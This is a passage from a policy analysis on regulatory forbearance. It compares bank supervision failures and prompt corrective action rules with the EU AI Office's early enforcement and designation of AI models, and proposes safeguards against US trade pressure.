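The review attributed some of the delay to a change in supervisory policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review is partly the Federal Reserve's account of its own failure, prepared under a vice chair who favoured tougher rules. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also found that supervisors had been slow to escalate.

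The repeated observation about interest-rate risk is stronger evidence of a failure to act than the 31 findings. Supervisors recorded the same weakness in three examinations and could have made it a formal finding after the first. Many of the 31 findings concerned governance and controls, not the interest-rate losses that started the run, and banks with several open findings usually survive.

### Rules that compel a first step

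After the thrift crisis, Congress gave supervisors less freedom to wait. The prompt corrective action rules in a 1991 law sort banks by capital and prescribe steps for each category. The table uses the current leverage ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its total assets. Banks must also meet several ratios based on risk-weighted assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
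|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The supervisor must normally also require a stronger step, such as selling shares, merging or replacing managers |
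| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The supervisor must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents why another action is better |

The exception in the last row expires after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. Supervisors keep some discretion, but they have to use it openly and repeatedly, and declining to act now takes at least as much work as acting.

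Early evidence was encouraging. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking more credit risk to compensate. But bank profits were also recovering in those years, which made it easier to add capital.

The rules did much worse in the next crisis. *Bank Regulation* (GAO, 2011) concluded that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimated that closing the banks that failed from 2007 to 2014 earlier could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the insurer's estimated closure costs.

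The main criticism is that banks reach the triggers too late. A bank's reported capital falls only after it recognizes its losses, and a bank in trouble has an incentive to delay that. *The Implementation of Prompt Corrective Action* (Jones and King, 1995) applied the rules to banks from 1984 to 1989 and found that the rules would have missed most of the banks already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank failed without reaching a trigger. It counted as well capitalized at the end of 2022 because its reported capital left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that don't depend on capital alone.

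An AI version should compel the Office to take procedural steps, not to designate. Nobody has a measure of model capability reliable enough to decide a case automatically. The Commission could commit to four steps:

1. If outside testers report that a model below the threshold comes within five points of the reference model on a dangerous capability, the Office opens a file within two weeks.
2. If its own tests confirm the result, it sends the provider a draft decision or records its reasons for not doing so within eight weeks.
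3. If a case reaches 13 weeks without a decision, the Office reports the reason to the European Parliament and renews it every four weeks.
4. If the provider announces that it will release the weights, the Office decides within a week whether to use the faster route.

The first trigger would also lag, because outside testers can usually test a model only after its release. The Office could add earlier triggers, such as a provider's own pre-release results or evidence that the provider distilled a leading model. Too many triggers would fill the Office's time with weak cases, so it should count the files each trigger opens and how many of them lead to a draft decision, then drop the useless ones.

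### Softer remedies

Authorities can also discourage inaction without compelling a particular step.

| Remedy | How it would work for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Every open file has a date on which someone must decide | Officials can keep moving the date |
| Recorded decision not to act | The Office writes down the evidence it had and what would change its mind | A careful record can justify a bad decision |
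| Outside audit | Auditors examine a sample of closed and inactive files each year | Auditors may lack technical staff and usually arrive late |
| A second body that can start the process | The scientific panel, or several national authorities together, can open a case | The AI Office still controls what happens next |

Recording decisions not to act is probably the best first step, because it takes little work and the other remedies depend on it. For example, an auditor can't examine a decision that nobody wrote down. The "act or explain" duty that applies to the ESRB's recommendations would make some of these records public, but the Office should also keep records for cases that began without an alert.

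American law provides an example of outside audit. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, currently $50 million, an inspector general must examine how the bank was supervised and explain the loss. Because these reviews begin only after a bank has failed, an AI equivalent should sample cases in which the regulator has not acted, before anything goes wrong. The European Court of Auditors could do this if it hired or borrowed people who understand AI model tests.

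US law also lets the deposit insurer recommend enforcement action against a bank to the bank's main supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't act within 60 days, the insurer can take the action itself under certain conditions. The AI Act's scientific panel has no comparable power.

EU courts offer little help when the Commission fails to designate a model. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a party can challenge an institution's failure to act only after calling on it to act. The institution then has two months to define its position, and a clear refusal is normally enough to end the case. The word "may" in Article 52(4) of the AI Act also makes it hard to argue that the Commission had a duty to designate.

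### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days later. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience representing providers and describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

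According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen asked companies how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

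Virkkunen said the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This saves staff time, but it also lets a provider avoid formal questions by keeping up informal talks. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, but a company does not risk a fine for leaving questions unanswered in informal talks.

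On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October and again in November, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

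The Office is small for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported 71 staff across the two teams, with about 40 more positions expected during 2027.

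The new posts would enlarge the two teams by more than half, but they would help little with cases that need attention this winter. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would take up almost a third of the safety team if each occupied six people. The search for dangerous models below the threshold would be the easiest work to postpone, because nobody outside the Office would notice the delay.

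### Undue caution or a sensible start

Critics think the Office has been too cautious. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

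Even before August, researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet also wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible with so few staff, but it would leave even less time for models below the threshold.

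In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter asking EU leaders for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their compute use.

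The second request matters more for designation. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold, and if nobody can check that figure, the Office may never look at the model. Fining OpenAI wouldn't solve this.

There is also a strong case that the Office started sensibly. It used its formal powers within about three weeks and asked follow-up questions when it needed more detail. Although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc wrote. If the Office opened its first case on a weak legal theory and lost, later providers would cite the judgment. Trade threats from Washington may also have slowed the Commission, but they aren't needed to explain the sequence of requests.

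On the evidence up to early December, the Office's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like an investigation than forbearance, because the Office used each step to seek information it didn't have. That judgment should change if by spring the Office has neither opened formal proceedings nor issued a reasoned decision to close the matter. By then it would have had the replies for months, and the legal question about testing would be no clearer than it was in October.

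Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs. This would shorten the wait for documents and make it harder for a company to reveal an incident in a blog post before the EU learns of it. But resident staff can grow close to the people they supervise, and they would probably never visit a small company whose model was below the threshold.

### Signs that waiting has become forbearance

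Outsiders can see some of the relevant signs themselves, while others require access to the file.

| What to check | Justified waiting | Forbearance | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | A named test or document, with a date | "We continue to monitor the situation" | Outsiders, if the Office publishes it |
| Reason for delay | Stays the same or changes because of a new fact | Changes whenever the previous reason expires | Auditors |
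| Requests to the provider | Each could change the decision | They repeat questions the provider has already answered | The provider and auditors |
| Deadlines | The Office extends them once, with reasons | They keep moving | Auditors |
| Response to silence | A formal request, then a fine | Another friendly meeting | The provider, and outsiders if there is a fine |
| Similar models | They receive similar treatment | Those of powerful companies wait longer | Outsiders, in part |
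| Specialists' advice | Managers record why they disagree | Specialists recommend action and the file goes quiet | Auditors |
| Protection in the meantime | The provider delays the release or limits access | The model keeps spreading unchanged | Outsiders |

One warning sign proves little, since an official's illness can delay a decision past its deadline. If the same file shows three or four, an auditor should ask for a decision within a month. In Silicon Valley Bank's case, an auditor could have found at least two by the summer of 2022, when successive examinations had shown that the bank managed interest-rate risk poorly and supervisors had still issued no finding on it.

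Outsiders can't yet fill in most of the table for models below the threshold. The Commission has announced no designation and published nothing about whether it looks for such models. Forbearance in the strict sense would require the Office to know of a model that qualifies, and nobody has shown that it does. But if the Office doesn't look, it will never have the facts that would oblige it to act. It could answer much of this criticism by publishing, twice a year, how many models below the threshold it had screened and tested, and how many files it had closed.

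## Protecting designation decisions from political and trade pressure

The AI Office might decide not to investigate a model for fear of angering a trading partner or hurting a European company. The Commission could also designate a foreign model to gain leverage in a negotiation. An outsider who sees only the result may be unable to tell either decision from an honest one.

### Where pressure can enter

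The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, not a separate agency. The Commission holds the power to designate, and its 27 members include the commissioners for trade and industry. The members can decide together or authorise one commissioner to decide, and Article 52 doesn't specify which. Before an important decision, the lead department normally consults other departments with an interest in it. Trade officials could therefore see a draft designation and ask for a delay without anyone outside the Commission knowing.

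The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but they can still weigh a tariff on cars against the safety duties attached to one AI model, which is part of a commissioner's job.

The Office also has mixed duties, because it both supervises models and supports European AI companies. Only about half of its staff work in the compliance and safety teams.

Most leading models come from American or Chinese companies, so almost any designation will affect a foreign provider. European governments have also defended their own companies. In November 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were lobbying for lighter rules. Mistral's chief executive joined European leaders in Dublin in November 2026 to discuss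 building the industry responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026). A small foreign provider would struggle to get a meeting like that, although the meeting isn't evidence of favouritism.

Pressure is easiest to apply before a case exists, because an official who never orders the tests leaves almost no written record, unlike a commissioner who blocks a finished draft.

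### Threats over digital rules, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has openly linked tariffs to EU digital law. In February 2025 it put the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act under review, according to the law firm Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer set out conditions for lowering the 50% tariff on European steel. Eunews (2025) noted that they addressed Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, as well as the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. According to European Newsroom, Lutnick said the two sides would "handle" steel and aluminium if ministers found a "balanced approach" to digital rules.

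Three weeks later Šefčovič replied that the rules were "democratically adopted" and that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025)). Greer's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral among others (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The threat against Mistral gives European governments a reason to worry about how the Commission treats American AI companies.

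In April 2026 the Commission agreed to a "digital dialogue" with the US but offered no changes to the law. "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation," Šefčovič told Corlin and Tadeo in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (2026). ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) reports that Greer described the discussions on the DMA as the first ever.

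By July the dispute had extended to designation decisions. In a letter to Trump, 25 Republican members of Congress objected that the Commission had designated Apple, Meta and Amazon but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress. They also argued that designating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services would burden them but not their European and Chinese competitors. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that they wanted an investigation under Section 301, the US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

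On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff (Hallam, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, 2026). Such an investigation would take months (Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*), and *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (Brandsit, 2026) found no sign of it on the official list three days later. In October the administration repeated that steel tariffs would stay unless the EU softened its DMA enforcement, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

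Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November US midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk relayed a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw Congress as a possible partner. But a president can impose Section 301 tariffs without a vote in Congress. The steel tariff was still 50% at the start of December (Euronews, *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%*, 2026), and Šefčovič had a renewed mandate to negotiate (Rádio RSI English, *EU Trade Commissioner to Resume US Tariff Negotiations*).

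The US think tank ITIF (2026) called the DMA's thresholds "reverse-engineered" because they mostly capture American firms. Six of the seven companies on Foo's list of gatekeepers have American parents, but this is weak evidence of bias because most of the largest platforms are American. A better test is whether the Commission would treat a European company with the same figures the same way. Officials can apply that test easily to a user count but much less easily to seven unweighted criteria, so an AI designation below the threshold would be more exposed to complaints of discrimination than most DMA decisions.

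### What the pressure changed

The US government has also opposed AI rules directly. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments opposing the code of practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025)). The Mission reportedly called the code "excessively burdensome", but the Commission refused to back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The final code appeared in July, about ten weeks late, and kept a chapter on safety and security.

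Companies also had a less public way to influence the drafting. A report described by Euronews (2025) alleged that large companies had privileged access to it, while smaller firms and civil society groups were mostly limited to voting on questions with emojis in workshops. An EU official told Euronews in May that American companies had not become less cooperative since the change of government in Washington.

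The Digital Omnibus is the hardest case to judge. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the Commission ruled one out. In November the Commission confirmed that "a reflection" on delay was under way, according to Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025). Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the law. The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November, would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2027 (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025).

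European officials said they had eased the rules to strengthen competitiveness, not because of Washington, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). One would expect them to say this either way, so the changes in the Omnibus are better evidence. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers and banks particularly disliked. Washington had concentrated on the DMA, the Digital Services Act and the code of practice. The Omnibus did not change the duties for systemic-risk models, as Constantin (2026) also observed in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. European pressure therefore probably explains more of the delay than American pressure, although both pushed in the same direction.

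If press reports are right, trade concerns delayed at least one decision about a single company. The news service MLex reported that Šefčovič had objected to a fine on Google planned for 1 September 2025. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine four days later, and Trump then threatened a Section 301 investigation, according to National Herald's *Trump threatens tariffs after EU fines Google €2.95 billion over adtech dominance*.

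| Claim | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Washington used tariffs to seek weaker digital rules | Public statements by Trump, Lutnick and Greer | Proven |
| The Commission discussed changes to the AI Act with Washington | A newspaper report citing the EU side | Likely |
| Trade concerns delayed a decision on one company | Press reports and a gap of four days | Likely, with a small effect |
| US pressure caused the delay to the high-risk rules | The timing fits, but European companies wanted the same thing | Unproven |
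| Pressure weakened the duties for systemic-risk models | The Omnibus did not change them | Evidence points the other way |
| Pressure stopped a designation below the threshold | No published record of which models the Office has considered | Unknown |

The Commission fined Google and designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2026 despite explicit threats. These decisions are good evidence that it can resist pressure once a case is public and nearly finished, but not that it can do so when deciding whether to open one.

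### Whether giving way would pay

Suppose designating an American model would prevent €100 million of expected harm, but would raise the chance of new tariffs by two percentage points. If those tariffs would cost the EU €10 billion, the expected cost is

0.02 × €10 billion = €200 million.

On these figures, a Commission that considered only this case would drop it. But if giving way encouraged the same threat in the next five cases, the EU would lose €600 million of protection in total. Standing firm once would be cheaper if it discouraged later threats. If Washington repeated the threat every time regardless, standing firm in all six cases would cost €1.2 billion, so giving way would be cheaper.

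The record doesn't settle which assumption is right. Fines in 2025 did not stop the threats in 2026, and concessions have not achieved much either. Corlin and Tadeo found that apparent flexibility in Brussels had brought no progress on steel, and EPIC (2026), a US digital rights group, noted that American leaders cited the EU's simplification plans as proof that its laws didn't work. The EU therefore has little reason to believe that declining to designate one AI model would lead to lower tariffs.

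The calculation also explains why some countries let independent bodies make such decisions. Threatening an official is less useful if the official cannot trade away a designation for a tariff cut.

### An independent agency

The strongest protection would be an agency outside the Commission, but EU law limits what such an agency could do. In its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice allowed EU institutions to delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court was more flexible in 2014, when it upheld a law that let the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, ban short selling in emergencies under detailed conditions.

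An AI agency could probably decide whether a model matches a reference model on specified tests. Its authority would be less secure if it also weighed all seven Annex XIII criteria and exercised the discretion that the word "may" gives the Commission in Article 52(4). Legislators could narrow the criteria, but designation would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

The EU's arrangement for failing banks suggests a compromise. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, prepares a plan for the bank, but the Court ruled in 2024 that the plan becomes binding only when the Commission endorses it. The process can be quick. The two bodies approved the sale of Spain's Banco Popular in a single morning in June 2017.

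The evidence that independence helps comes mostly from central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without clearly slower growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a financial industry hostile to inflation could cause both the independence and the low inflation. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) found that reforms giving bank supervisors more independence were associated with fewer bad loans. Countries that make such reforms may also be improving supervision in other ways, which may explain part of the effect.

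These findings apply only partly to AI. The public can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for harm from AI models, so an independent AI agency could perform badly for years before anyone noticed. Creating one would also take years and split an already small supervisory staff.

### Protections inside the Commission

Other protections could work within the present structure, some of them without new legislation.

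| Protection | Who uses it | Evidence that it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | The chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board serves one five-year term | Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that in developing countries, frequent changes of central bank governor went with higher inflation | A poor appointee is hard to remove |
| Separate technical finding | The European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and the Commission decides, explaining any departure | The Commission almost always follows the agency | Two bodies can blame each other |
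| Published criteria and reasons | The Commission's merger control | After courts annulled three merger bans in 2002, the Commission appointed a chief economist and set up internal review panels | Slower decisions, and more material for the provider's lawyers |
| Votes by several people or bodies | FSOC needs two-thirds of its members and the Treasury Secretary | Little, because the veto gives the government of the day control | A few members can block action |
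| Log of contacts | The US telecoms regulator requires lobbyists on many pending matters to file summaries of their meetings | It makes lobbying visible, but there is little evidence that it changes decisions | People may avoid useful contacts or move them off the record |
| Automatic review dates | FSOC reviews designations every year | GE Capital changed its business and FSOC released it | Each date is a new occasion for bargaining |

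Publishing a log of meetings would disclose talks with foreign governments, which the Commission's transparency rules generally don't cover. For AI designations, those talks could be more important than meetings with lobbyists, many of which the Commission already discloses.

Requiring a supermajority would do more harm than good, because outside pressure will usually aim to stop a designation. If all 27 commissioners voted and two-thirds had to agree, ten could block the decision, compared with 14 under the present rule. The EU treaties set the simple majority, so an ordinary law couldn't change it. A better safeguard would be to make departing from a technical finding harder than following it, as the rules for medicines do.

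An AI designation with an expiry date could become a bargaining chip in negotiations over other matters. In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss stock exchange rules as equivalent to the EU's for only one year, and linked renewal to progress on a broader treaty with Switzerland. It extended the recognition once and let it lapse in June 2019, although the quality of the Swiss rules was not the main dispute. The Office should therefore review the evidence for a designation on a fixed date, but the designation should stay in force until the Commission decides otherwise.

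Fixed terms would help most if they applied to the official who signs the technical finding, who could currently be transferred after an unwelcome result. A single five-year term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would reduce that risk, though the official's budget could still be cut.

### The case for political control

A designation can affect trade, investment and relations with allies. Officials with expertise in cybersecurity tests may know nothing about steel jobs, and voters cannot remove them if they judge badly. On this view, a commissioner should be free to decide that a modest gain in safety isn't worth a trade war.

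Insulation from political pressure can also protect bad supervision. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent of ministers, but its own auditors later criticised how lightly it had supervised the mortgage lender Northern Rock before the bank's collapse in 2007. An independent body may still meet the industry every week, and it may recruit from the companies it supervises because few other people have the necessary skills.

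These are good reasons not to give a small group of experts the final word, but they don't justify letting commissioners or their staff influence the test results. Whether a model matches the most advanced ones in cyberattack skills is a factual question, and winning an election doesn't give anyone the authority to decide it. The Commission should decide openly whether the EU should accept a trade dispute over that model, because that is a political choice.

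Political control also provides less accountability than its defenders suggest if nobody records the decision. Voters don't elect commissioners directly. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds vote, and it can't question a decision it doesn't know about. Publishing the technical finding would let Parliament question the decision and help outsiders catch errors and industry influence among the experts.

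Independence would not stop foreign retaliation either. EU courts had reviewed some of the fines Trump complained about in July, but the judges' independence didn't make those fines acceptable to the US government. The protections can make it harder for a tariff threat to change a finding, but the EU may still have to bear the tariff.

### An alert during trade talks

Suppose the mid-sized company behind the distilled model is American, and the scientific panel sends an alert about the model's cyberattack capabilities while Šefčovič is negotiating over steel. The table shows how the case would proceed under the 13-week timetable proposed earlier, first under the present rules and then with a signed technical finding, a log of contacts and a deadline for a published decision.

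| Week | Present rules | With the three protections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel sends a confidential alert | The same |
| 2 | The Office asks the panel for more information, which pauses its deadline | The Office can pause once, then has to open or close the file with written reasons |
| 4 | A trade official phones to ask whether the case could wait, and nobody has to record the call | The person who takes the call logs its date and purpose |
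| 8 | Tests show that the model matches the reference model, but the result stays in the Office | Three assessors sign the finding, and the panel and the provider receive it |
| 10 | The trade department asks for a delay, and officials rewrite the draft to sound less certain | The trade department adds its objection in writing and cannot edit the finding |
| 13 | The file is still open, and the Office owes nobody an explanation | The Commission designates the model or publishes its reasons for not doing so |

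Under the present rules, nobody has to lie or break the law for the case to disappear. Each official can defend a short delay, and the talks may last longer than the model. For a model that stays in use for a year, the 13-week timetable meant a decision on day 121 and extra duties for 67% of its life. A further six months of waiting would reduce that to

1 − (121 + 182) / 365 ≈ 17%.

Member states would probably learn of the case through the AI Board. A government could press for designation if it has a competing company at home, or for delay if it has a large steel industry. The log should include calls from these governments too.

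Even with the protections, the Commission could refuse to designate the model because of the talks, but it would have to publish that reason beside a finding that the model was as capable as the leading ones. Some commissioners would rather designate the model than face that embarrassment. Others might publish a vague reason, so the panel should be able to comment on it. If the Commission postponed the decision, it should set a date to revisit it and ask the company to restrict the model's cyberattack functions until then.

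The protections would also help if the Commission wanted to use the case as leverage. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) describes how Washington's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 hardened European attitudes. A commissioner might then welcome a designation that hurt an American company. If the model had scored well below the reference model, the signed finding would make the designation hard to defend in court.

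Publishing the log during the talks could damage them, and EU law on access to documents already protects international relations from harmful disclosures. The Commission could give the entries to the European Court of Auditors immediately and publish them six months after the decision. It could introduce the log and the signed finding through its own internal rules, before anyone has to choose between acting on an alert and avoiding a tariff.
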